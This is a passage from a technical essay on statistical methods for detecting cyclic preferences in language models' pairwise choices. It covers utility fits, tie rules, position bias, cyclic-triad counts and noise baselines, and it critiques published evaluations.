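Jiang and colleagues concluded that the longer-loop part was very unlikely to occur in practice, citing an earlier result that limited it to densities below about 1/N. Under Kahle's later theorem, the upper limit for 500 items is nearly seventy times higher.

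The upper limit is the density at which compared pairs that belong to no closed triangle disappear. Only longer loops can test such pairs. The calculation that earlier gave about 680 of them at a density of 7.2% gives 1.4 at 13.7% and 0.2 at 15%. The theorem describes very large graphs, so with 500 items, aiming for 15% would be safer than aiming for 13.7%.

With 7.2% of pairs compared, the design has 8,466 independent loops and about 7,700 closed triangles, but some of the triangles are redundant. If all six pairs among four items are compared, and the log-odds add up to zero around three of the four triangles, they must also add up to zero around the fourth. About 350 groups of four have all six pairs compared, so at most 7,350 of the triangles are independent. Triangle checks therefore miss at least 1,100 or so of the independent loops, about 13%.

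This gap is smaller than the number of closed triangles might suggest. If the log-odds were independent noise with equal variance, the scores would account for about 6% of their squared size, the triangle part for 82% and the longer-loop part for 12%. For log-odds, the closed triangles therefore capture most of the inconsistency among the compared pairs.

The gap between the density given by Mazeika and colleagues' rule and Kahle's limit depends on the number of items. For 50 items, the rule gives a density of 46%, above the limit of 34%. It falls below the limit at around 100 items, and for 5,000 items it gives 0.98%, compared with a limit of 5.1%.

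Whether a longer-loop part can exist also depends on how the researcher picks the pairs, because Kahle's theorem assumes they are picked at random. In simulations with 16 items, *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) found that two methods of active pair selection narrowed the range in which one could exist. Mazeika and colleagues use a different selection rule, so their graph could have more or fewer such loops than a random one.

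There is no such threshold for majority preferences. If the researcher also compares each item in the earlier cycle of kayak, mug, parrot and horse with the $10 note, and the model always prefers the note, the graph has four closed triangles, each made of the note and two neighbours on the cycle. Together they fill the loop, so the longer-loop part is zero. But none of the triangles is cyclic, because the note beats the other two items in each. The cycle rate among closed triangles is therefore 0%, even though the model's preferences among the original four items still form a cycle.

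The log-odds do reveal the problem. Adding the sums around the four triangles cancels the comparisons with the note and leaves the sum around the four-item loop. That sum isn't zero, so at least one triangle must have a non-zero sum. A researcher who only counts cyclic triads would miss the cycle, but could find it by removing the note and running a topological sort.

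## Why a good utility fit does not rule out cycles

Researchers who fit utilities to a language model's choices usually report how well the utilities predict those choices, and a high score looks like evidence of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues argue that random answers are extremely unlikely to produce a good fit over many outcomes, so a good fit can distinguish data generated by a utility function from random data. They tested this on a simulated model that chose every answer by coin toss. Utilities fitted to its answers predicted 50.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 92% for GPT-4o.

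The good fit shows that GPT-4o isn't choosing at random. But a model can follow a single ranking in almost all comparisons and still have cyclic preferences among some outcomes, and those cycles may barely affect the accuracy of the fit.

### A fit always returns a ranking

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models assign each item a single number, its utility, so the fitted model always ranks the items, even when the language model's answers contain a cycle. The cycle can appear only as a difference between the choices the utilities predict and the choices the language model made.

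Suppose a model picks the kayak over the mug 80% of the time, the mug over the parrot 80%, and the parrot over the kayak 80%. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. A model that was indifferent between the three would get the same scores.

A Thurstonian model with a separate standard deviation for each item can fit better. If the parrot's standard deviation is very large, the model predicts 80% for the kayak over the mug and very nearly 50% for both of the parrot's comparisons. This fit treats part of the cycle as noise, and describes a language model that prefers kayaks to mugs and has no settled preference about parrots. In a real design, the parrot's comparisons with other items would limit how large its standard deviation could get.

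Cycles are only one of several reasons why a fitted utility's predictions can differ from the language model's choices. With twenty answers per pair, sampling error alone will give some close pairs the wrong majority. The language model's choice probabilities may also follow a different curve from the one the researcher assumed. A single accuracy figure does not separate these causes.

### From accuracy to a cycle rate

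How many cycles a given accuracy allows depends on which pairs the utilities get wrong. In the simplest case, a model has a true ranking but reverses each pair with probability e, independently of the others. Utilities that match the true ranking then have an accuracy of 1 − e.

Take three items that rank A, B, C. The majorities form a cycle in two cases:

- The model reverses only A and C, with probability e(1 − e)².
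- It reverses A and B as well as B and C, but not A and C, with probability e²(1 − e).

The two probabilities add up to

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

At an accuracy of 92%, e is 0.08 and the cycle rate among all triads is 7.4%. For 500 items, that is about 1.5 million cyclic triads. At an accuracy of 50%, the formula gives 25%, the rate if every comparison were a coin toss. A cycle rate of 1% would need an accuracy of 99%.

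The formula assumes that the model is as likely to reverse the best and worst outcomes as two neighbours in the ranking. This is not very realistic, because most choosers make their mistakes on close pairs, and those mistakes create fewer cycles. If the model reverses a single pair, the two items form a cyclic triad with each item ranked between them, and with no others.

Suppose instead that the model picks at random between any two items up to 42 places apart and makes no mistakes on other pairs. Those close pairs make up 16% of all pairs, and the model gets half of them wrong, so its accuracy is again 92%. A triad can now be cyclic only if its middle item is within 42 places of both the others. Even then, the chance of a cycle is only a quarter, so the cycle rate falls to 1.0%.

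Errors could also fall on the pairs that are farthest apart in the ranking. If the model reverses exactly those pairs that are at least 359 places apart, it again gets 8% of pairs wrong, but 15% of triads are cyclic.

| Which pairs the model reverses | Accuracy against the true ranking | Cycle rate among all triads |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the pairs up to 42 places apart | 92% | 1.0% |
| 8% of pairs, at random | 92% | 7.4% |
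| All pairs at least 359 places apart | 92% | 15% |

An accuracy of 92% is compatible with a cycle rate of 1%, but is no reason to expect it. To find out which row applies, a researcher can plot the share of wrong predictions against the gap in fitted utility. If nearly all the errors are at small gaps, the cycle rate is probably low, although a small group of items could still be an exception.

### Filling in the missing answers

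Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last step in their fitting procedure. After fitting the utilities, the researcher uses them to predict the model's choices on pairs it was never asked about. The researcher then adds the predictions that are confident enough to the data as "pseudolabels", as if the model had given those answers, and fits the utilities again.

All of these added answers come from one ranking, so they can't form a cycle among themselves. Any cycles in the real answers remain, but they are now mixed with a large amount of transitive data that the language model didn't produce.

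With 500 items and 8,965 compared pairs, 115,785 pairs are missing. Suppose a model reverses 8% of pairs at random, so that its true cycle rate is 7.4%, and the researcher fills in every missing pair from the true ranking. Only 0.57% of the pairs in the completed data are reversed, so the formula gives a cycle rate of about 0.57%, about a thirteenth of the true rate. A confidence threshold would leave some close pairs unfilled, which would reduce this error but not remove it.

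Mazeika and colleagues always measure accuracy on randomly chosen pairs held out of the fit, so the pseudolabels can't inflate it by being counted as correct predictions. Measuring fit or counting cycles on the completed data could mislead, because some of the labels there are themselves predictions from the utilities.

### A circle of 51 outcomes

Suppose a model ranks 449 of the 500 outcomes consistently. The other 51 sit together at one place in the ranking, so each of the 449 either beats all of them or loses to all of them. The 51 form three blocks of 17. The model prefers everything in the first block to everything in the second, everything in the second to everything in the third, and everything in the third to everything in the first. Within each block, it ranks the outcomes consistently.

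Any triad with one outcome from each block is cyclic. There are 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 of these among the group's 20,825 triads, or 23.6%. Choosing by coin toss would make 25% of triads cyclic on average, so by this measure the model is nearly as inconsistent within this group as random choice.

The accuracy of the utilities hardly changes. A ranking that puts the first block above the second and the second above the third gets only the pairs between the first and third blocks wrong. These are 17 × 17 = 289 of the 124,750 pairs, or 0.23 percentage points of accuracy. No ranking can do better, because the 4,913 cyclic triads include a set of 289 in which no two triads share a pair, and any ranking must get at least one pair wrong in each triad.

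A real fit would probably do slightly worse. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the complete data would give the same score to outcomes that have the same rank within their blocks. The fit would then get about half of the 867 pairs between blocks wrong and lose about 0.35 percentage points of accuracy. That loss would still be hard to notice, because an accuracy of 92% measured on 1,000 held-out pairs would have a standard error of 0.86 points.

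Looking for cyclic triads directly isn't much better in a sparse design. At a density of 7.2%, a random design compares all three pairs in about eight of the group's triads, and about two of those are cyclic. The chance that none is cyclic is between 16% and 20%. Even if the researcher finds two, they are among about 7,700 fully compared triads. If ordinary mistakes on close pairs make 1% of those triads cyclic, the two from the circle will be hard to distinguish from about 77 others.

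The misfit is concentrated in this group, which helps someone who already suspects it. The random design compares about 92 pairs within the group, and the best ranking gets about 21 of them wrong. But for a model with 92% accuracy overall, about 700 of the compared pairs contradict the ranking, and nothing distinguishes those 21 from the rest.

### Which models forbid which patterns

A good fit is evidence for a particular model of choice, and different models rule out different patterns. The Thurstonian model rules out majority cycles but allows violations of strong stochastic transitivity. In the earlier example with unequal standard deviations, the first item beats the second 92% of the time but beats the third, which has the lowest mean, only 69% of the time.

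The Thurstonian model requires a condition between the weak and strong ones. If x beats y and y beats z, x must beat z at least as reliably as the weaker of those two preferences. How reliably one option beats another depends on the difference in their mean utilities divided by the standard deviation of the difference in utility. For x and z, the difference in means is the sum of the other two differences, and the standard deviation is at most the sum of the other two standard deviations. The ratio for x and z is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios.

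The 90–90–70 chooser fails this test because 70% is lower than both other probabilities. No Thurstonian model fits this chooser exactly, even though the chooser has no majority cycle.

What prevents cycles in the Thurstonian model is symmetry. The difference between two independent normal utilities is spread evenly around the difference between their means, whatever the standard deviations are. Any independent utilities with symmetric distributions would prevent them for the same reason. So would utilities that all have the same distribution apart from a shift up or down, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the distributions can have any shape, independent utilities can produce a majority cycle, as three unusual dice show. Each number is equally likely:

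- Die A shows 2, 4 or 9.
- Die B shows 1, 6 or 8.
- Die C shows 3, 5 or 7.

All three dice average 5. Each pair has nine equally likely results, and A beats B in five of them, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. If a model's utilities for the kayak, the mug and the parrot behaved like these dice, each joint draw would rank the three items consistently, but the model would prefer the kayak to the mug, the mug to the parrot and the parrot to the kayak, each 56% of the time.

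| Model of choice | Majority cycle | Violation of strong stochastic transitivity | x beats z less reliably than x beats y and y beats z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, or Thurstonian with equal standard deviations | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Thurstonian with unequal standard deviations | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Independent utilities of any shape | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
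| Any mixture of rankings | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last two rows still have limits. Since no mixture of rankings can produce the 90–90–70 chooser, all four models rule it out.

A majority cycle therefore rules out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fit, but not the broader idea that a language model draws a utility for each item and picks the item with the higher one. The dice cycle would also be hard to detect in practice. With twenty answers per pair, each recorded majority matches the true one 61% of the time, so all three match only 23% of the time. The Thurstonian fit would predict a choice probability of about 50% where the true value is 56%, and this error of about 6 points is smaller than the 11-point standard error of each estimated probability.

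### Testing the Bradley–Terry model

A researcher can test whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce, instead of asking whether the fit is good. Makur and Singh developed such a test for the Bradley–Terry model.

They begin with a random walk over the items. The walk tries one of the compared partners of its current item and moves there with the probability that the partner beats the current item. In the long run, the walk spends a share π(x) of its time at each item x. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these shares are proportional to e^θ(x), and every compared pair satisfies

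$$\big(\pi(x)+\pi(y)\big)\,P(x \text{ over } y) = \pi(x)$$

The test estimates the shares from the data and adds up the squared differences between the two sides, with a correction for sampling error. The correction requires at least two answers per pair in each order. If the total exceeds a threshold, the test rejects the Bradley–Terry model.

Makur and Singh measure the distance from the model as the square root of the summed squared errors in the choice probabilities, divided by the number of items. They ask how large this distance must be for a test to keep its false alarms and misses reasonably low, even in the worst case. With n items and k answers per pair in each order, the answer is a constant times

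$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

If every pair has been compared, no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. That result leaves open the limit for other comparison graphs. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) sets up a similar test for a wider family of models and proves lower limits for several kinds of graph. Its upper and lower limits match, up to a constant factor, when every pair has been compared.

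For 500 items and ten answers in each order, 1/√(nk) is 0.014. Suppose the model with the circle of 51 outcomes follows the circle 90% of the time, and Bradley–Terry scores fit everything else. The fit predicts about 50% for the 867 pairs between blocks, so it is off by 0.4 on each. The distance is 0.033 (2.4 times 0.014) when all pairs are compared, and 0.009 (0.6 times 0.014) when only 7.2% are. The sparse design therefore cuts the distance to about a quarter, while the scale for detecting it stays the same. Because the constant is unknown, we can't tell from these numbers whether the test would detect the circle in either design.

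The guarantees also depend on the shape of the comparison graph. It must be connected, and no item may have vastly more partners than another. It also needs expansion, which means that the items can't be split into two large groups with few comparisons between them. If most items are compared only with others of similar rank, the graph could fail this last condition, because the top and bottom of the ranking would be linked only through the middle.

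A random graph meets these conditions with high probability once the mean number of partners is a large enough multiple of ln n. The total number of answers then grows as kn ln n, the same rate as Mazeika and colleagues' budget. But Makur and Singh's main theorem also requires an item with at least (ln n)⁴ partners. For 500 items that is about 1,490, more than the 499 partners an item can have. A weaker version requires only ln n partners, or about six, but raises the detectable distance by a factor of about 1.6.

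Two of the assumptions are hard to meet with language models. First, the graph must not depend on the answers, but active pair selection uses the answers to choose pairs. Second, choice probabilities must stay away from 0 and 1, but models often give the same answer twenty times out of twenty. The guarantees weaken quickly as probabilities become extreme. For example, if probabilities range from 1% to 99%, the bound on the ratio between the largest and smallest share is about 9,800 for a complete graph and seven times that for a random one.

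The theory does not specify the constant in the threshold, so Makur and Singh set the threshold from data. One method simulates many Bradley–Terry choosers on the same pairs, with the same number of answers, and takes the 95th percentile of the test statistic. The other reshuffles the real answers. It follows recorded answers from loser to winner until it returns to the starting item, then reverses every answer in that loop. In a Bradley–Terry model both directions are equally likely, so repeated reversals remove any cyclic tendency. In their simulations with up to 100 items, the two methods gave similar thresholds for both complete and random graphs.

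They also applied the test to eight cricket teams, and it rejected the Bradley–Terry model over most of the periods they examined, partly because home teams had an advantage. A language model that favours the option labelled "A" has a similar bias. A test that keeps the two orders of each pair separate would then reject the Bradley–Terry model even if the choices averaged over both orders followed it perfectly.

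Rejecting the Bradley–Terry model does not prove that there is a cycle. One of the choosers that Makur and Singh simulate as a violation of the model follows a single ranking and picks the higher-ranked item 72% of the time in every pair, so it has no majority cycles. It violates the model because if A beats B 72% of the time and B beats C 72% of the time, A should beat C 87% of the time, not 72%.

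Passing the test does not guarantee that the fitted ranking is reliable. Makur and Singh construct an example with every pair compared in which the Bradley–Terry ranking puts one item above another even though the second has the higher average chance of winning. In this example, the distance from the model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as the detection limit for a fixed number of answers per pair. The fitted ranking can therefore be misleading when the distance from the model is about the smallest the test can detect.

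### Modelling the cycles directly

Singh and Davidov go beyond testing for cycles and try to identify them. They split the strengths of preference into a transitive part and a cyclic part, as the Hodge decomposition does when every pair has been compared. They then write the cyclic part as a sum of cyclic triads, each with its own strength, and look for the sum that uses the fewest triads.

This rule is needed because the same cyclic part can be described in many ways. For example, a single cycle among the mug, the parrot and the horse can also be written as a combination of three cycles that all include the kayak, with the kayak's comparisons cancelling out. The rule selects the one-cycle description because it is simpler.

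The paper proves that its procedure recovers the underlying cyclic structure with enough data and under suitable conditions. Its main assumption is that the simplest description is the true one, which the paper acknowledges generally can't be tested directly. The paper develops the decomposition for complete graphs but says this requirement can be relaxed. In a sparse graph, no sum of closed triangles can describe the longer-loop part.

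Their statistical model also assumes real-valued measurements with equally large errors, and they discuss two-way choices only as an extension. Log-odds estimated from a language model's answers don't have equal errors. With twenty answers, the standard error is about 0.45 at a choice probability of 50% and more than 1 at 95%.

Even the simplest description may not be unique. Singh and Davidov give an example with six items in which two different sets of four triads describe the same cyclic part. They consider this unlikely in practice because it requires exact cancellations. It could happen on a larger scale in the circle of 51 outcomes. If the preferences between blocks are all equally strong, 289 of the 4,913 triads are enough to describe the cyclic part, and there are a vast number of ways to choose them. Real preferences would vary in strength, but with noisy data a procedure might not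 be able to distinguish these descriptions. It might still find the right 51 outcomes, because all these descriptions involve the same pairs.

Researchers who train language models have begun to use a similar split. The usual method trains a reward model on human judgements of which response is better, and this model gives each response a single Bradley–Terry score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that such scores can't represent cyclic preferences. Their model keeps the score and adds a cyclic part, which gives each response a direction in space. It can place three groups of responses a third of a turn apart and favour each group over the next one around the circle. The scores remain useful because the cyclic part alone can't always represent a response that beats every other response in a cycle.

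Huang and colleagues report that the combined model consistently outperformed models with only one of the two parts on a benchmark of preference judgements, including a gain of 1.23% with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. These improvements don't measure how common cycles are, since the combined model is more flexible and did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers. But a small gain in accuracy wouldn't mean that cycles are unimportant either, because the circle of 51 outcomes lowers a ranking's accuracy by only 0.23 points. The combined model can also predict a cycle among pairs that nobody has compared, so the researcher would know which questions to ask.

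## Computing a cycle rate and comparing it with noise

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers have more than one way to decide whether a triad is cyclic. The simplest is to ask about each pair once and check whether the three answers form a cycle. This gives a single-answer rate. A researcher can also ask about each pair many times and check whether the three majority preferences form a cycle, which gives a majority rate. And a researcher who has choice probabilities can calculate the chance that three fresh answers would form a cycle in either direction:

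$$P(A \text{ over } B)\,P(B \text{ over } C)\,P(C \text{ over } A) + P(B \text{ over } A)\,P(C \text{ over } B)\,P(A \text{ over } C)$$

Averaging this chance over many triads gives an expected cycle rate. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate as one of two measures of how coherent a model's preferences remain after further training.

These rates can be far apart for the same chooser. Suppose a chooser follows the Bradley–Terry model and takes A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70%, and A over C 84.5%. The chance that three answers form a cycle is

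$$0.70 \times 0.70 \times 0.155 + 0.30 \times 0.30 \times 0.845 = 0.152$$

With one answer per pair, the answers therefore form a cycle 15% of the time. The chooser's majority preferences don't form a cycle, because all three match the ranking A, B, C. A researcher could truthfully report a cycle rate of 15% for single answers or 0% for majority preferences. Majorities recorded from twenty answers per pair would still cycle about once in 800 attempts.

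The expected rate and the single-answer rate estimate the same quantity, but the expected rate gives a more precise estimate from the same data. With twenty answers per pair, a researcher could group the answers into twenty separate single-answer triads, which would estimate the 15.2% rate with a standard error of 8.0 percentage points. The expected-rate formula in effect uses all 8,000 combinations of one answer from each pair, and its standard error is 3.9 points.

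Neither rate shows whether the majorities cycle. The 90–90–70 chooser has no majority cycle, but its expected rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 25%, the same as for three fair coin tosses. A chooser that follows a majority cycle 80% of the time on each pair has an expected rate of 52%.

An expected rate above 25% does rule out a Thurstonian model. Go around the triad from A to B to C and back to A, and write the three choice probabilities as ½ + x, ½ + y and ½ + z. The formula then simplifies to

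$$\tfrac{1}{4} + xy + yz + zx$$

If A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, then x and y are positive and z is negative. The cycle rate can exceed 25% only if A's margin over C is smaller than xy/(x + y), which is less than both x and y. A Thurstonian chooser prefers A to C at least as strongly as it holds the weaker of the other two preferences, so its expected cycle rate is at most 25% in any triad.

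This only helps if the researcher uses choice probabilities taken directly from the language model's answers. A cycle rate computed from a fitted Thurstonian model's probabilities is at most 25%, however circular the answers were. For the 80% cycle, a Bradley–Terry fit predicts 50% for every pair, which lowers the expected cycle rate from 52% to 25%.

The single-answer and expected rates also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. If the model answers with a single token, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every choice in a given presentation order, without changing which option the model chooses more often in that order. The 15% in the first example would fall to 4.7% even though no preference changed direction.

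The cycle rate also depends on which triads the researcher examines. Nutter and colleagues average it across 1,000 triads of consecutive items in the fitted ranking. Neighbouring items are the hardest to tell apart, so even a noisy chooser with perfectly transitive underlying preferences will have a high rate there. If a Bradley–Terry chooser takes each item over the next one 55% of the time, its expected rate for three neighbours is 24%. A researcher can infer almost nothing from that figure about the rate among all triads, where most items are far apart.

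A reported cycle rate means little unless we know which statistic was used and which triads were counted. Mazeika and colleagues report a rate of less than 1% for the largest models. That would be more impressive if it were computed from single answers, which can form cycles through noise alone, than if it were computed from majorities.

### Chance levels and ties

A model that tosses a fair coin for every answer has a cycle rate of one quarter, because two of a triad's eight possible answer patterns are cycles. This chance level applies to single answers, and to majority answers if ties are impossible.

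With twenty answers per pair, ties are common. A fair coin gives exactly ten heads in twenty tosses 17.6% of the time, and the chance level then depends on what the researcher does with a tie:

| What the researcher does with a tie | Rate if the model tosses a fair coin | Rate if every pair is tied |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks it with a coin toss | 25.0% | 25% |
| Drops any triad that contains one | 25.0% | Undefined |
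| Keeps the triad but counts it as not cyclic | 14.0% | 0% |
| Gives the win to whichever item comes first in a fixed list | 24.2% | 0% |
| Treats it as indifference and counts every violation of transitivity | 39.6% | 0% |

A tie isn't a preference, so a triad with a tied pair can be kept and counted as not cyclic. This rule lowers the chance level, and the effect grows as the number of answers per pair shrinks. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, collected ten answers per pair from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, five in each order. With ten answers, a fair coin ties 24.6% of the time, and the rule lowers the chance level from 25% to 10.7%.

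The last rule in the table also counts inconsistencies that are not cycles. If the model prefers the kayak to the mug but is indifferent between the parrot and each of them, no utilities can represent its preferences, because the mug and the kayak would both need the same utility as the parrot. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the classical count of cyclic triads to such cases. It shows that when ties are allowed, all four triads among four items can be inconsistent, for example if the model prefers the kayak to the mug and the parrot to the horse, and the other four pairs are tied. Without ties, at most two of the four triads can be cyclic.

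This rule is too strict for language models, because a tie in twenty answers doesn't establish indifference. An item with a true choice probability of 0.6 ties about 12% of the time. I would drop triads with ties or break the ties at random, and report how many there were. However, dropping them removes the close pairs where cycles are most likely, which matters more if an algorithm deliberately picked close pairs.

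An odd number of answers avoids ties altogether, but then the researcher can't ask equally often in both orders.

### A model that always picks the first option

Position bias can produce ties on every pair. If a model always picks the first option and the researcher asks about each pair ten times in each order, each item in a pair wins ten of the twenty comparisons. The choice probabilities are then all 0.5, the expected rate is 25%, and the majority rate is anything from 0% to 25%, depending on the tie rule.

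The single-answer rate depends on how the researcher ordered the options:

- If the earlier item on a fixed list always comes first, the answers follow the list perfectly and the rate is 0%.
- If the researcher picks the order at random for each pair, the rate is 25%.
- If the three questions are "kayak or mug", "mug or parrot" and "parrot or kayak", the answers always form a cycle.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) asks language models which of two households should get housing help first, or which of two emergency patients is more urgent. It randomizes the order of the two options and uses a temperature of 0.1, so each answer is usually the model's most likely one for that order. Position bias can still produce cycles.

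Autenrieth follows Mazeika and colleagues in treating a switch between orders as a sign of indifference. Averaging the two orders turns the switch into a tie, whether the model chose at random or always picked the first option. Reporting the orders separately distinguishes these cases and requires no extra comparisons. With ten trials per order, a model that chooses at random picks a given option about five times in each order, while a model that always picks the first option picks it ten times in one order and never in the other.

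### Counting cyclic triads from wins alone

When the researcher has compared every pair and there are no ties, it isn't necessary to check triads one by one. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, whom some papers cite as Kendall and Smith, showed in 1940 that the number of wins for each item is enough. In the form that Pokharel and colleagues use, the number of cyclic triads among n items is

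$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

where s_i is the number of other items that item i beats. This is the same count as the earlier formula with wins and losses.

The formula works because every triad without a cycle has exactly one item that beats both others, and a cyclic triad has none. An item with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triads. Adding these counts over all items gives the number of triads without a cycle, and the rest are cyclic.

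Suppose the kayak and the mug each beat three of the other four items, the parrot beats two, and the horse and the $10 note each beat one. In a transitive triad, one item beats the other two, so we can count these triads by counting the pairs of items that each item beats. This gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7. Five items make ten triads, so the other three are cyclic.

Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistence, usually written ζ, which compares T with the largest number of cyclic triads possible:

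$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

ζ is 1 if no triad is cyclic and 0 if the number of cyclic triads is the maximum possible. For the five items, that maximum is 5 and ζ is 0.4.

Random choices make a quarter of all triads cyclic on average, which gives a mean ζ above zero. The mean is 3/(n + 1) when the number of items, n, is odd and 3/(n + 2) when it is even. With five items, a model that chooses at random scores 0.5 on average, which is higher than the 0.4 in the example. With 50 items it scores 0.06, and with 500 it scores 0.006. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels on maps and charts, uses software that reports the number of cyclic triads expected from random choices alongside ζ, which makes results from small sets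 of items easier to interpret.

Pokharel and colleagues show that, for large sets, ζ approaches 1 − 4r, where r is the cycle rate among all triads. A cycle rate of 1% corresponds to a ζ of about 0.96.

A high ζ doesn't mean the answers are repeatable. A model that picked a new ranking at random for each run and followed it perfectly would score 1 every time. Conversely, *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) points out that participants can agree closely with one another on inconsistent choices.

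Both the formula and the coefficient are valid only when every pair has been compared. With 8,965 randomly chosen pairs among 500 items, each item would have about 18 wins on average, and the sum in the formula would be around 100,000. The formula would then give roughly 20.6 million cyclic triads, nearly four times the possible maximum, because it would count every triad with a missing pair as cyclic unless one item beat both of the others. ζ would be about −3.

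When some pairs are missing, the researcher has to check the closed triangles directly. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the cycle rate among closed triangles is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all triads. This result requires the researcher to include each pair independently and with the same probability, regardless of the answers. To estimate ζ, they multiply the cycle rate among closed triangles by the ratio of all triads to T_max and subtract the result from 1.

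In a test on a simulated Bradley–Terry chooser with 30 items and a true ζ of 0.859 (a cycle rate of 3.9%), the average estimate stayed close to the true value at every density from 20% to 100%, but individual estimates varied more at low densities. At 20%, only about 32 triangles are closed and one or two of them are cyclic, so any single estimate is poor. The guarantee doesn't cover active pair selection.

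### Building a noise baseline

A cycle rate of 25% shows what a model without preferences would produce. Researchers usually want to know something else, namely whether a model with transitive preferences and noisy answers could have produced the observed rate. The answer depends on how many pairs are close, how many times the researcher asked about each one, and which triangles are closed. Simulation takes all of this into account:

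1. Fit a transitive model of choice, such as Bradley–Terry, to the language model's answers.
2. Use the fitted choice probabilities to simulate answers on exactly the same pairs, with the same number of answers in each order.
3. Compute the cycle rate from the simulated answers, with the same statistic and the same tie rule.
4. Repeat the simulation, say 1,000 times, and see where the observed rate falls among the simulated ones.

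The average simulated rate is the noise baseline. If 10 of the 1,000 simulated rates are at least as high as the observed one, noise of the assumed kind would produce a rate that high about 1% of the time.

Suppose a Bradley–Terry chooser has 500 items with scores evenly spaced from 0 to 10. Its true majorities never cycle, but its single answers form cycles in about 3.7% of all triads. Majorities recorded from twenty answers per pair form cycles in about 0.3% of triads if ties are broken at random. In a random design with about 7,700 closed triangles, noise alone would therefore create about 285 cycles in the single answers and about 23 in the recorded majorities.

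If a researcher found 77 majority cycles among these triangles, the rate would be only 1%, but that would be more than three times the baseline, and the simulated counts would have a standard deviation of only about five. The result would therefore be strong evidence of cycles. A single-answer rate of 1% would be no evidence of cycles, because it would be well below the baseline for the same chooser.

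The baseline also depends on the items, so a baseline from one list can't simply be applied to another. If the scores ran from 0 to 20, fewer pairs would have close scores, and the single-answer rate would fall to 1.1%.

Drawing random subsets of different sizes from a fixed list of items should leave the average cycle rate unchanged for any chooser, including a Bradley–Terry one, because every triad is equally likely to be drawn. Pokharel and colleagues varied the number of items this way for three language models and found that the cycle rate stayed about the same. They compared this with their proof that a Bradley–Terry chooser's cycle rate falls in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of items, when the items are equally spaced and more are added at the same spacing. They concluded that the models behave quite differently from the Bradley–Terry model. Since random subsets should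 produce a constant rate for either kind of chooser, their result doesn't show whether the models produce more cycles than noise would. Comparing each model's cycle rate with a baseline fitted to its own answers could show this.

### What the transitive model assumes

Chawla and colleagues build a baseline without assuming a particular curve. They calculate each item's Borda count, which is its average choice probability against all the others. They then assume that the choice probability for a pair depends only on the gap between the two Borda counts, and fit a curve that never falls as the gap grows and passes through 50% at a gap of zero. From this curve they simulate 1,000 sets of answers, with the same number of answers per pair as in the data. Their statistic measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity, but the same simulation would work for majority cycles.

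The Borda count suits their complete design. In a sparse design, a strong item that happened to face strong opponents would get a low count. Fitted utilities are a better basis there because they account for the opponents.

Their baseline also assumes that every item is equally noisy. That assumption fails for the language model that ranks 499 items consistently but chooses at random whenever the parrot is involved. A Thurstonian model can represent those choices without any cycles by giving the parrot a huge standard deviation. A baseline with equal noise would instead put the parrot somewhere in the middle of the ranking and predict that it reliably loses to the best items and beats the worst. The baseline would then predict too few recorded cycles, and the researcher could mistake the parrot's noise for cyclic preferences.

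A Thurstonian baseline with a separate standard deviation for each item would avoid this mistake, but it can treat part of a real cycle as noise and so predict too many cycles. Running both baselines seems sensible, because a rate above both is much better evidence of cycles than a rate above only one.

Errors in the fit can also bias the baseline. If there are few answers per item, the fitted scores tend to be more spread out than the true ones, so the simulated chooser picks the higher-scored item too often and the baseline is too low. Researchers can check for this by simulating a chooser with known scores, fitting the model to its answers, and seeing whether the procedure recovers the right baseline.

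If a model has position bias, simulating its answers from a pair's average choice probability overstates the noise. Suppose the model chooses the kayak over the mug 90% of the time when the kayak is listed first and 30% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 0.6, and the number of kayak wins in twenty answers simulated at 0.6 has a standard deviation of 2.2. Simulating ten answers at 0.9 and ten at 0.3 gives a standard deviation of 1.7. The error is extreme for a model that always picks the first option. Every real pair is tied, so the cycle rate is 0% if triads with ties count as not cyclic. Simulating twenty coin tosses per pair gives a baseline of 14%, so the model would look far more coherent than expected from noise alone.

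Chawla and colleagues run a separate test for each combination of wording and order, each with its own Borda counts, fitted curve and simulated answers. Each test has fewer answers per pair, but differences between wordings or orders can't be mistaken for cycles.

A rate close to the baseline is weak evidence that the preferences are transitive. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) compares a test based on counting cyclic triads with one that combines information from all the comparisons. In its simulations, counting triads had limited power to detect departures from a model with one score per item, because each triad uses only local information. Many such departures create no majority cycles, so the limited power partly reflects a difference in what the two tests measure. Still, a researcher who finds no excess of cycles should be cautious about concluding that a single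 set of utilities explains the answers.

### Standard errors when triangles share pairs

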